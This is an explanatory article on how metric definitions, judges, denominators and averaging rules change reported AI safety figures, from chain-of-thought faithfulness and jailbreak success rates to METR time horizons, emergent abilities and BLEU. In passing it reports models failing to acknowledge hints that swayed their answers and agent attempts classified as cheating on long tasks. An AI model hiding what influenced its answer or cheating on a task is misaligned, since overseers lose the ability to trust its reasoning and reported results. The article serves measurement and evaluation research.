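# How Metric Definitions Change Reported Results in AI Safety Research

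## What a reported number is made of

In machine-learning research, a metric is a rule for turning a set of test results into one number. AI safety researchers rely heavily on metrics, publishing figures such as the share of harmful requests that a chatbot grants or the share of its written explanations that mention what influenced the answer. Companies, regulators and other researchers then quote these figures, usually without the rule. This can mislead readers, because researchers often use different rules.

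DeepSeek-R1 is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reveals what influenced the answer. One test adds a hint toward a wrong answer to the question and checks whether a model that takes the hint also acknowledges it. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that R1 acknowledged such hints 39% of the time. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports 94.8% using a program that searches for telltale phrases and passes the remaining cases to a panel of three language models, and 74.8% when a different language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, read the same answers.

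The 39% came from a different prompt, a different version of R1 and a different classifier, so the gap between 39% and 94.8% cannot be attributed to definitions alone. But Young got both 74.8% and 94.8% by scoring the same 1,193 answers in two ways, so the model's behavior cannot explain any of the 20-point difference between them.

### The parts of a rate

Suppose a study's headline result is that a model misbehaved 12% of the time. Someone had to make at least six decisions to produce that figure.

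The unit of analysis is whatever a metric counts once, such as a prompt, an attempt, a response or a user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The user figure is larger, though both describe the same traffic, because a person may send hundreds of messages and is counted if even one shows such signs. The definition of what counts can also change along with the unit. For suicide, the same document gives 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The ratio between those two figures therefore doesn't isolate the effect of counting users instead of messages.

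The success rule states what an output must do to count. In Young's study, the rule could require the reasoning either to mention the hint or to depend on it. A model may write that the professor suggested B, work through the chemistry, and report that it also arrives at B. That answer counts if a mention is enough, but not if the reasoning must depend on the hint. The choice of success rule can change a result greatly. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports an estimate by the nonprofit evaluator METR that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human 11.3 hours, if attempts classified as cheating count as failures. If they count as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, far outside the range where METR trusts its test.

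The judge is the person, program or model that applies the success rule to each output. A judge's mistakes can distort results even when its accuracy is respectable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two systems on which half of all attacks succeed. A judge that correctly judges 80% of each system's outputs can report a success rate of 60% for the first system and 46% for the second, because it counts more failed attacks as successes on the first and misses more real successes on the second.

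The denominator is the number of cases a rate is divided by, after any exclusions. Young gave twelve models 498 questions with five kinds of hint, which makes nearly 30,000 hinted runs if every run finished. The faithfulness rate is a conditional rate, meaning it is computed only over cases that met an earlier condition, here the 10,276 runs in which the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning failed to acknowledge the hint in about 30% of those 10,276 runs. The same failures are roughly 10% of all hinted runs.

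A reported number also depends on how results are averaged. Sonnet's faithfulness rate is 69.7% as a pooled average, which weights all 10,276 cases equally. It is 63.3% as a macro average, which takes the rate for each of the five kinds of hint and weights those rates equally. The macro average is lower because the kind of hint with the lowest rate, 35.5%, supplied only 650 cases and so has little effect on the pooled average. METR uses a compromise between the two methods in its estimates of task length. It weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family of similar tasks, so a big family counts for more than a small one, but less than in proportion to its size.

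Last, normalization rescales a raw score against reference points such as chance, a baseline or a maximum. On hints that appeal to a professor's opinion, Young's phrase-search pipeline and Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same verdict in 56.5% of cases, which sounds like middling agreement. But the pipeline called 97.3% of those cases faithful and Sonnet 53.9%, and two judges with those habits would agree about 53.7% of the time if their verdicts were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, sets chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1:

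$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The result is 0.06, or almost nothing.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) divides the process into only three steps: selecting the items, scoring each one, and aggregating the scores. In these terms, ordinary accuracy keeps every item, scores each one 0 or 1, and takes the mean. A finer split is useful for safety work, mainly because "scoring" combines the success rule with the judge, and a study can change either one without changing the other.

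### The quantity being estimated

Together, the six parts define what statisticians call the estimand, the exact quantity that a reported number is meant to estimate. Researchers use the term most deliberately in drug trials. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) distinguishes the estimand from the estimator (the method of calculation) and the estimate (the resulting number). It calls for researchers to specify, before they design a trial, the treatments they are comparing, the patient population, the variable they will record for each patient and how they will summarize that variable across the population.

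Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to explain why this matters for AI. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on standard care. This is a fair comparison of survival. If the researchers had followed the patients on the new treatment for only two years, it would look better even if it did nothing, because fewer people die in two years than in three. Enrolling ten thousand more patients would make both percentages more precise but wouldn't make the comparison fairer. They concede that no competent medical study would do this, but they find that the same mismatch is common when researchers compare attacks on AI systems.

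The mismatch is harder to see when one word covers both quantities. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency, uses accuracy as an example. An evaluator who reports 80% accuracy may mean accuracy on a benchmark's fixed list of questions, or on the wider universe of questions that the list is supposed to represent. The two estimates are close, but their error bars differ because a claim about the wider universe has to account for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark.

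Clinical trials have long had a denominator problem too. When some patients stop taking a drug because of its side effects, researchers can count them as failures and assess the drug in everyone who was prescribed it, or they can assess it only in patients able to tolerate it. Both approaches are legitimate, but the FDA guidance warns against simply comparing the patients who stopped one treatment with those who stopped the other, because the two groups may consist of different sorts of people. Faithfulness rates have the same problem. Young's denominator is 554 cases for one model and 1,308 for another, and these need not be the same questions, so some of the difference between the two models' rates may come from which questions each model was swayed on.

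### Choices, bugs, noise and validity

Two figures for the same thing can disagree because their definitions differ, but there are other possible reasons, the most familiar being sampling noise. A study tests a model on a sample of tasks, and a different sample would have given a different figure. METR's main metric is the 50% time horizon, the human completion time of tasks at which a model is estimated to succeed half the time. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Testing on more tasks would narrow an interval like that, but more data would not close a gap caused by different definitions. The overall rates from Young's pipeline and from Claude Sonnet 4, 82.6% and 69.7%, differ by about 13 points, even though each has a margin of less than one point either way.

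A bug differs from a choice of definition because it makes the program compute something its makers did not intend. With a choice of definition, the program works as intended, but another competent analyst might have chosen differently. METR's time horizon offers examples of both. To find the horizon, METR fits a curve for each model that relates the length of a task to the chance of success. Until March 2026, the fitting program included an extra penalty term that made the curves too shallow. METR (2026) calls this term a mistake, and removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In the same article, METR treats several other curve shapes as reasonable, though they would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. It also considers it reasonable to leave out publicly available tasks, which lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Some of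 the choices that METR regards as open therefore change the horizon more than the bug did.

It's also not obvious that everyone would call the penalty a mistake. It pulled the slope of every curve toward zero, which METR now sees no good reason to do. But when METR instead pulled the slopes toward their common average, predictions on held-out tasks kept improving as the pull got stronger, and a version with one shared slope for all models predicted best of everything METR tried. So constraining the slopes was sound, but zero was the wrong value to pull them toward. An analyst who had included the original penalty in the definition from the start could have defended it as a modelling choice, though not a very good one.

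Only checking the program against a written definition can settle such a dispute, and often there isn't one. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed studies of jailbreaks, which are prompts or settings that get a system to comply with requests it should refuse. They found that definitions of the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals judged to have been achieved, were frequently ambiguous, and that the accompanying code often left out the calculation. Readers of those studies can't tell whether an unexpected detail in the calculation is a bug or a deliberate choice.

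A metric can also lack validity, meaning that it does not measure what it is named after, even when it is precisely defined, correctly programmed and computed on plenty of data. Chouldechova and colleagues give a deliberately absurd example, in which a response counts as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". Every laboratory would get the same number, but it would not measure safety. Their real example is a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts that includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers this request helpfully gets a higher unsafety score.

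Faithfulness scores have a validity problem that changing the judge cannot fix. All of Young's classifiers read only the visible text, which cannot by itself establish whether the model's internal computation relied on the hint. Young argues that the classifiers differ because mentioning a hint and depending on it are separate concepts that share a label, not because of measurement error. That is persuasive for the professor example, but less so for the case where Claude Sonnet 4 counted the vague phrase "expected format" as an admission that the model had used a hint hidden in the question's metadata. Young had no human labels to check the classifiers against, so some of the gap between them may be misjudgment.

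### Silent changes and the damage they do

A change of definition is silent when the metric keeps its name while its formula differs. "Top-1" attack success is a good specimen. Imagine two jailbreak templates and four harmful goals, where each template works on a different pair of goals. In one usage, which Chouldechova and colleagues find in a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, a goal counts as achieved if any of the attacks achieves it, and the Top-1 rate is 100%. In the paper that introduced an attack called GPTFuzzer, Top-1 means the success rate of the single best template, and the rate is 50%. On paper the formulas differ only in where the maximum goes:

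$$P\left[\max_{\tau} s_{\tau} = 1\right] \quad \text{and} \quad \max_{\tau} P\left[s_{\tau} = 1\right]$$

Here $\tau$ runs over the templates, and $s_{\tau}$ is 1 when template $\tau$ achieves a goal. The expression on the left is always at least as large as the one on the right, so an author who uses it reports an equal or higher score for the same attack.

A metric can reasonably keep its name when its definition changes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* logs the correction of March 3, 2026, labels the old and new sets of tasks 1.0 and 1.1, and links to the analysis code. OpenAI warns that its future figures on distressed users may not be comparable with its past ones. Anyone who reads those pages can follow the change, but someone who compares a February time horizon in an old news story with an April one in a new story will see the same name and no log of the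 change.

How much a change in measurement matters depends on what it affects. Sometimes it changes the scores but leaves comparisons between models mostly the same. DeepSeek-R1 scores 20 points lower when Claude Sonnet 4 replaces the phrase-search pipeline, but it only drops from fourth to fifth among Young's twelve models. Such a change can still be serious if a decision depends on a fixed threshold.

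A changed ranking is worse, since most readers want to know which system is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. When a rule-based judge scored the results, one jailbreak succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

The most serious effect of a metric's definition is on the conclusions drawn from it, which can lose their support even when no ranking changes. NIST notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in accuracy on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider universe of similar questions. The same model is ahead in both cases, but the second result doesn't support the claim that it is better at that kind of question. Similarly, the inventors of one attack called it more effective than a rival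 because it scored 89% and the rival scored 31%. Their attack had 392 tries at each goal and the rival had one, so those percentages can't show that it is stronger, though it may well be.

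## What the arithmetic alone shows

Some effects of a metric's definition can be shown without an experiment. If two formulas rank the same small table of numbers differently, anyone can check this by hand, and no later finding about models can change it. The numbers can be invented, and the cause of the difference is clear because only the formula changes.

### Weights and missing cases

Suppose two invented models are tested on the same 100 prompts, 90 on everyday topics and 10 on weapons. Model A gives unsafe answers to 9 of the everyday prompts and 1 of the weapons prompts. Model B gives unsafe answers to none of the everyday prompts and 5 of the weapons prompts. The pooled average is 10% for A and 5% for B, so B looks safer. The macro average, which is the mean of the two group rates, is 10% for A (from 10% and 10%) and 25% for B (from 0% and 50%), so A looks safer.

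Both averages are valid, but they measure different probabilities. The pooled figure is the chance of an unsafe answer to a prompt drawn at random from the full list. The macro figure is the chance when a group is picked at random first, and then a prompt within it. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) gives this interpretation for a closely related metric. The weapons prompts carry 10% of the weight in the pooled figure and 50% in the macro figure, and the ranking reverses at 20%. METR's square-root compromise would give them 25%, which puts B's unsafe rate at 12.5%, so A still looks safer than B.

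Researchers often don't justify their choice between the two averages. Opitz collected the reasons that papers give for using macro metrics and found mostly brief remarks about "imbalanced" data that didn't explain how the metric deals with the imbalance. In a safety test, whether pooling makes sense depends largely on where the group sizes came from. It makes sense if the testers sampled prompts from real traffic, because the sizes then reflect how often users ask each kind of question. If the testers wrote only ten weapons prompts because they ran out of time, the size of that group is a poor guide to how much weight it should get.

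Dropped cases can reverse the same ranking. Suppose that 60 of B's 100 runs crashed before producing an answer. Its 5 unsafe outputs are 5% of all runs but 12.5% of the 40 valid ones, while A, which never crashed, stays at 10%. A simple identity connects B's two rates:

$$\frac{\text{unsafe}}{\text{all runs}} = \frac{\text{valid}}{\text{all runs}} \times \frac{\text{unsafe}}{\text{valid}} = 0.40 \times 0.125 = 0.05$$

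B was unsafe in 5% of all the runs started and 12.5% of the runs in which it answered. Neither rate necessarily predicts how B would behave if it stopped crashing. The 12.5% would be a good prediction only if the crashed runs would have been unsafe as often as the others. Without that assumption, a B that never crashed could have been unsafe on anywhere from 5 to 65 of the 100 prompts.

When every model is tested on the same groups of prompts, a model that does better in each group also does better overall, however the groups are weighted. Dropping cases removes that guarantee if it gives each model its own denominator. Suppose model C is unsafe on 1 of 10 easy cases and 36 of 90 hard ones, and model D on 18 of 90 easy cases and 5 of 10 hard ones. C has the lower rate on both easy cases (10% against 20%) and hard cases (40% against 50%), but its pooled rate is 37% and D's is 23%. This reversal,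 known as Simpson's paradox, can occur with conditional rates like Young's, whose denominators differ from model to model.

### Repeated tries

Suppose a model misbehaves on a certain prompt with probability $p$ each time, and the tries are independent. It behaves well on one try with probability $1-p$, and on all of $k$ tries with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that it misbehaves at least once is therefore

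$$1-(1-p)^k$$

We can compare two more invented models by the share of prompts on which they misbehave at least once. An erratic model has an independent 10% chance of misbehaving on each try at any prompt, so its expected rate is 10% with one try, 19% with two, 27% with three and 65% with ten. A consistent model always misbehaves on 20% of prompts and never on the rest, so its rate is 20% however many tries it gets. The erratic model therefore looks safer with one or two tries and more dangerous with three or more.

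A one-shot rate does not determine an at-least-one-of-k rate. A model with a one-shot rate of 10% could have an at-least-one-of-ten rate as low as 10%, if it always fails on 10% of prompts and never fails on the rest, or as high as 65%, if it has a 10% chance of failing on every prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues found this in real attacks, where the one-shot rate stayed nearly flat across most settings while the at-least-one-of-49 rate rose.

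Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how the average depends on the spread. If $f(p)$ describes how the one-shot rates are distributed over prompts, the average rate is

$$1-\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp$$

On any single prompt, the chance of no success in $k$ tries shrinks exponentially. But two earlier studies, one of mathematics problems and one of jailbreaks, had found that the average success rate over prompts approached 100% much more slowly, following a power of $k$. Schaeffer and colleagues attributed the difference to a small number of prompts with tiny success rates, which account for most of the remaining failures once the easier prompts have succeeded. For example, if one-shot success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of no success in $k$ tries is $1/(k+1)$, so about 9% of prompts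 have no success after ten tries. If every prompt had a rate of 50%, which gives the same one-shot average, only 0.1% would have none. Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the data from both studies and found that success on individual problems and prompts did follow the exponential pattern.

Recent benchmarks contain real reversals of this kind. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can plan the construction of DNA molecules, giving each model ten attempts at each of 50 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 19.0% of its attempts (95 of 500) and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 16.4% (82 of 500), but Sol solved 66% of the tasks at least once (33 of 50) and Opus only 58% (29 of 50). The ranking switches because Opus's successes are concentrated on fewer tasks, as in the invented example. The confidence intervals on the single-attempt rates overlap heavily (12% to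 27% for Opus, 11% to 22% for Sol), so it's unclear whether Opus is really ahead on single attempts.

Someone who needs reliability will care instead about the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed, which is $p^k$ on a single task. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) includes both quantities. Kimi K3 passed 29% of single runs on it and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 28%, but their rates for passing all eight runs were 0% and 18%. Grok 4.6 passed 47% of single runs, yet its rate for passing all eight was level with Gemini 3.8 Flash's. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking work, the two quantities rank Opus and Gemini in opposite orders. In one setting, Opus passed all eight attempts on 6 of 25 tasks and Gemini on none, but Gemini passed at least one attempt on 19 tasks and Opus on 17.

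These formulas assume that attempts are independent and that each attempt at a given task has the same chance of success. *Bank-World* states this assumption for the all-of-k case. An attacker who learns from each refusal violates it, so the formulas can't predict how often such an attacker would succeed.

Researchers must also decide what counts as a try. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, counts all attempts, including those whose output breaks the rules. It contrasts this with running the agent until it has produced three compliant programs, which takes more runs but always gives the user a working set. The invented model B crashes on 60% of runs, so on average ten runs yield four answers, and ten answers take 25 runs.

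### Ratios and headroom

Interpretability researchers often ask how much of a network's behavior a small part of it can reproduce. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the full network scores 10 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the part scores 8 and 2. There are two obvious ways to get a percentage:

$$\frac{8+2}{10+1} = 91\% \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{8}{10}+\frac{2}{1}\right) = 140\%$$

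The 91% is a ratio of averages. It weights each prompt by the full network's score, so the prompt with a score of 10 counts ten times as much as the other. The part's overshoot on one prompt also offsets its shortfall on the other. The 140% is an average of ratios, which weights both prompts equally. A prompt on which the full network scores close to zero can dominate this average. If the full network's lower score were 0.1 instead of 1, the average of ratios would be 1,040%, while the ratio of averages would be 99%.

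The two metrics can also rank parts differently. A second part that scores 7 and 1 has a ratio of averages of 73% and an average of ratios of 85%. If a perfect copy scores 100%, the original part is closer on the ratio of averages, off by 9 points rather than 27, but the second part is closer on the average of ratios, off by 15 points rather than 40.

Normalization can do the same to a ranking of improvements. Say a training method raises one model's score from 0.70 to 0.85 and another's from 0 to 0.30. The raw gains are 15 and 30 points, so the second model seems to have benefited more. Some researchers instead divide the gain by the headroom, meaning the distance from the starting score to the maximum:

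$$\frac{0.85-0.70}{1-0.70} = 50\% \qquad\qquad \frac{0.30-0}{1-0} = 30\%$$

The first model benefited more when measured by the headroom figure, which is the share of errors that the method removed. Its error rate fell by half, from 30% to 15%, while the second model's fell by 30%, from 100% to 70%. Which figure is better depends on whether the reader cares about extra correct answers or the share of errors removed. A third option is to divide the gain by the starting score, which gives 21% for the first model but is undefined for the second, since it started from zero.

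### Two formulas called macro F1

Researchers commonly evaluate classifiers, such as a filter that labels messages harmful or harmless, with precision and recall. Precision for a class is the share of items labeled as that class that actually belong to it. Recall is the share of items belonging to the class that are labeled as such. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either one is low.

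With several classes, researchers often report "macro F1", and Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, pointed out that the name covers two formulas. Write $P_i$ and $R_i$ for the precision and recall of class $i$, and $\bar P$ and $\bar R$ for their averages over all $n$ classes. The formulas are

$$\text{averaged F1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{2P_iR_i}{P_i+R_i} \qquad\qquad \text{F1 of averages} = \frac{2\bar P\bar R}{\bar P+\bar R}$$

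One of their tables of counts shows how far apart averaged F1 and the F1 of averages can be. Applied to a message filter, the counts represent 100 harmful messages and 10,100 harmless ones. The filter flags all the harmful messages and 10,000 of the harmless ones, and lets the other 100 through. For the harmful class, recall is 100% and precision is about 1%. For the harmless class, precision is 100% and recall is about 1%. Each class has an F1 of about 0.02, so averaged F1 is also about 0.02. But precision and recall averaged across the two classes are both about 0.505, so the F1 of averages is about 0.505 too.

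This filter is wrong on 98% of messages, so a score of 0.505 is hard to defend. Opitz and Burst also give a version with the same number of errors, but 5,000 in each direction, and both formulas then give 0.02. The F1 of averages was higher in the first version because all the errors ran in one direction.

Opitz and Burst (2019) proved that the F1 of averages (computed from mean precision and mean recall) is never lower than averaged F1 (the mean of per-class F1 scores), and that the two are equal only if precision equals recall in every class. The gap can get arbitrarily close to 0.5 when the number of classes is even. For an odd number $n$, the limit is $0.5 - 1/(2n^2)$, or about 0.44 with three classes. The choice of formula can also change rankings. In one of their examples, a bias toward one class raises the F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers averaged F1 from 0.49 to 0.48.

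Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1, or at least saying which formula was used. In the 2024 article, Opitz is slightly more favorable to the alternative, the F1 of averages, suggesting that it can be read as a measure of agreement between two annotators. The article also describes a weakness of averaged F1. People choose it to treat all classes equally, but a class's precision depends on how common the other classes are, so the score can change when only the mix of classes changes.

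### All-or-nothing scoring and sudden jumps

A metric can also change the shape of a trend without changing the ranking. The best-known dispute of this kind began when Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They wrote that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models. This concerned safety researchers because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

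Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring produced many of these jumps. Suppose a correct answer consists of $L$ tokens, the small units of text that a model produces one at a time, and a model gets each token right with probability $p$. If the tokens are independent, the whole answer is right with probability $p^L$, while the expected number of wrong tokens is $L(1-p)$. Here are five invented models, from smallest to largest, on answers of ten tokens:

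| Model | Chance of getting each token right | Expected wrong tokens | Answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by one at each step, but the share of fully correct answers stays near zero for three models and then rises sharply. On a 100-question test, each of the two smallest models would more likely than not score exactly zero, which makes the later rise look even more abrupt. A hard cutoff has a stronger effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a benchmark counts a success only when a continuous score passes a threshold, so steady progress looks like a sudden jump.

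Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic problems answered by OpenAI's GPT-3 family. On longer answers, exact-match accuracy jumped as model size increased. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to correct them, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They concede that real tokens are not independent, but the curves still had roughly the predicted shape. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labeled emergent by hand.

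The arithmetic result is hard to dispute, since the outputs were fixed and only the scoring changed. The same paper's automated search of BIG-Bench is weaker evidence. It found possible emergence under at most 5 of 39 metrics, using a score that divides the total rise in performance by the median step between models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that this score can miss obvious jumps. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total rise is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. That is below the threshold used in the search, even though the last model scores 70 points higher than the one before it.

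Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) later tested whether any jumps remain when the metric is continuous, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models and plotted their test scores against pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, accuracy stayed at the guessing rate of 25% until the loss fell below about 2.2. The probability the models gave to the correct choice, a continuous metric, also started to improve only at that point. This is good evidence that early scores can fail to predict later ones, but weaker evidence for sudden jumps, because performance climbed gradually past the threshold.

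Part of the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores may come from the wrong answers. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how these scores are calculated from raw probabilities. On the ARC Challenge science exam, the raw probability of the correct answer tracked training compute closely for about 90% of questions. When they divided that probability by the total probability of all the listed options, the result tracked compute closely for only 40%. The total includes the probability of each wrong option, which rises and falls as models grow. A continuous metric can therefore still be hard to extrapolate.

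Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found jumps that were not caused by using accuracy as the metric. They trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting points. At some sizes the models split into two clusters, those that had learned to add longer numbers than they had trained on and those that had not. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error. The average over all runs rose fairly smoothly with size, because a growing share of runs succeeded. A researcher who trains one model at each size may therefore correctly report a jump, while one who averages over many runs would correctly report a gradual rise.

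Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied jumps during training in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. In the Pythia models, the probability of the correct next token stayed very small, then jumped between two saved versions of the model. They copied attention patterns, which control what preceding text the model draws on, from the later version into the earlier one, and this reproduced most of the jump. Theirs is the most convincing of the replies because they found a cause inside the network as well as a jump in a continuous score. But their main tests used single prompts and models of at most 410 million parameters, so the finding may not carry over to large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that metric choice explains some reported cases of emergence but not all.

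### When a ranking is safe

The five models in the table keep their order under both metrics, and there is a general reason for it. Suppose a change of metric replaces every system's final score $s$ with $g(s)$, where $g$ is the same for all systems and always increases. Then

$$s_A > s_B \quad \text{exactly when} \quad g(s_A) > g(s_B)$$

and the ranking cannot change. Raising a probability to the tenth power is a function of this kind, and so is taking its logarithm. A pass mark is not quite, because it is flat on either side of the threshold. It can't reverse two systems, but it can turn a real difference into a tie. Even a fallible judge is harmless to the expected ranking if it makes errors at the same rates on every system, provided it flags real successes more often than failures.

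Changing a metric's definition can change a ranking when the effect varies by system or by item. The effect varies by system when some systems crash more than others, or when one attack gets more tries than another. It varies by item when groups of items get different weights, or when the score on each prompt is divided by the full network's score on that prompt.

Repeated tries reversed the ranking of the erratic and consistent models, even though the function $1-(1-p)^k$ is increasing and the same for both. This happened because the function applies to each prompt's rate before the averaging. It raises a rate of 10% to 65% but leaves rates of 0% and 100% unchanged, so its effect on the average depends on how a model's failures are spread over prompts. Using the same increasing function for every model is guaranteed to preserve their ranking only if the function applies to the scores being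 ranked. Schaeffer and colleagues met this condition when they converted log probabilities into probabilities, so the order of models within each question and the rank correlations with compute stayed the same. Dividing by the options' total probability could change the order, because that total differs from model to model.

Preserving the ranking of improvements requires a stricter condition. An increasing function can stretch one part of the scale more than another, so a smaller gain may become the larger one. Gains are guaranteed to keep their order only if every score undergoes the same linear rescaling, such as converting fractions to percentages. Dividing by headroom doesn't meet this condition because the divisor depends on each model's starting score.

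The ranking can stay the same even when these conditions are broken. If one model is less likely to misbehave than another on every prompt, it still ranks better under any weighting of the prompts and any number of independent tries.

Arithmetic can prove that a reversal is possible, but not how often one happens. The examples of models A and B were chosen to reverse, and the largest gaps need extreme data. In simulations by Opitz and Burst with mildly skewed classes, the two macro F1 formulas differed by at most about two points. *BenchBench-Cloning* allows a small check on real results. Sivakumar and colleagues weight all 65 tasks equally, although 50 are planning tasks and 15 are design tasks. Giving the two sets equal weight instead reverses 2 of the 28 pairs among their eight systems and turns a five-point lead into a tie in a third. The confidence intervals on the original scores already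 overlapped in all three pairs. One benchmark can't establish a typical rate of reversal, which would require recomputing many published results.

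## One metric name, several programs: translation scores and multiple-choice accuracy

Few published results come with the outputs a reader would need to recompute them. An easier test is to score one system with two programs that compute a metric of the same name, then compare the scores. Researchers did this for machine translation in 2018 and for language models in 2023. Both times, the scores differed by enough to make comparisons between systems unreliable.

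### How BLEU depends on what counts as a word

BLEU scores a machine translation by how many of its word sequences also appear in a human translation, called the reference. The program finds the share of the translation's single words that occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. A word earns credit only as many times as the reference contains it, so a system can't gain by repeating "the". If $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the four shares, the usual formula is

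$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where BP is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

The formula doesn't define what counts as a word. That depends on a separate step, tokenization, which splits the text and may or may not detach punctuation. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an extreme example. Researchers write signs as labels such as "HAMBURG1*", where the asterisk is part of the label. If the labels are left whole, 4 of the 7 labels in one system's output match the reference, as does 1 of the 6 pairs of adjacent labels. A common default setting splits off each asterisk as a separate word. With that setting, 7 of 11 words and 5 of 10 pairs match, and all 5 matching pairs contain an asterisk. The score rises from 10.18 to 25.61, although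 the translation is the same.

Over a whole test set of ordinary text, the effect is smaller. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) scored one system's entries in an annual translation contest, covering twelve language directions, using three common ways of splitting words. The highest and lowest scores differed by about 1.0 point on average and by 1.8 at most. From German into English, the system scored 31.2 with a widely used tokenizer and 33.0 with the contest's own. From English into Russian, the contest's tokenizer gave the lower score, 32.0 against 33.3, so readers can't convert one kind of BLEU into the other by adding a constant.

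Other settings also affect the score. Ignoring capital letters raised the German-to-English score from 33.0 to 34.2, and adding a second reference translation raised an English-to-Finnish score from 22.04 to 25.25. Even the size of one popular English-German test set was uncertain, because it exists in versions of 2,737 and 3,004 sentences. Post scored a single system, so the experiment can't show that rankings change, but the differences were often larger than the improvements papers claimed for new methods.

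### A version string, and who used it

Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that downloads the reference translations and splits the words itself, then prints a short string recording its settings. The string in Post's example records that capitalization counts, that the translation is from English to German, and that there is one reference. It also gives the smoothing rule (what to do when no sequence of some length matches), the test set, the tokenizer and the program version. Two scores with identical strings are comparable. Many earlier papers lacked such a written definition of the metric. Post tried to work out the settings behind seven influential papers and couldn't determine them for four, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

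The fix spread slowly at first. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) covers 769 papers from 2010 to 2020, 98.8% of which used BLEU. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers compared their own systems with scores copied from earlier papers, and some of these still didn't use SacreBLEU. Others used it but left out the version string, or compared its scores with those from a different program.

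Marie and colleagues showed how copying scores can mislead by rescoring a Chinese-to-English system from a 2020 contest. Its score rose from 36.6 to as high as 39.5 when they changed only how they processed the output and the reference. The five best entries in that contest scored between 35.9 and 36.9. Converting the text to lower case gave the system 38.2. If its team had reported that score and copied its rivals' scores, the system would have gone from a tie for third place to an apparent win by 1.3 points.

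Nobody knows how many papers reached a false conclusion this way. Marie and colleagues counted risky practices, and they accept that papers with these practices may still have reached the right conclusions. Their count of papers that used SacreBLEU is also rough, because they assumed that papers that didn't mention the program hadn't used it, and they counted any paper that used it to score at least one system.

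The same problem arose in research on systems that write comments for computer code. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020) found papers in this field using several variants of BLEU under the one name. Some variants score each sentence and average the scores (an average of ratios), while others add up the matches over the whole test set before dividing (a ratio of averages). In one example, changing the tokenization moved one variant's score by more than 15 points and another's by nearly 40.

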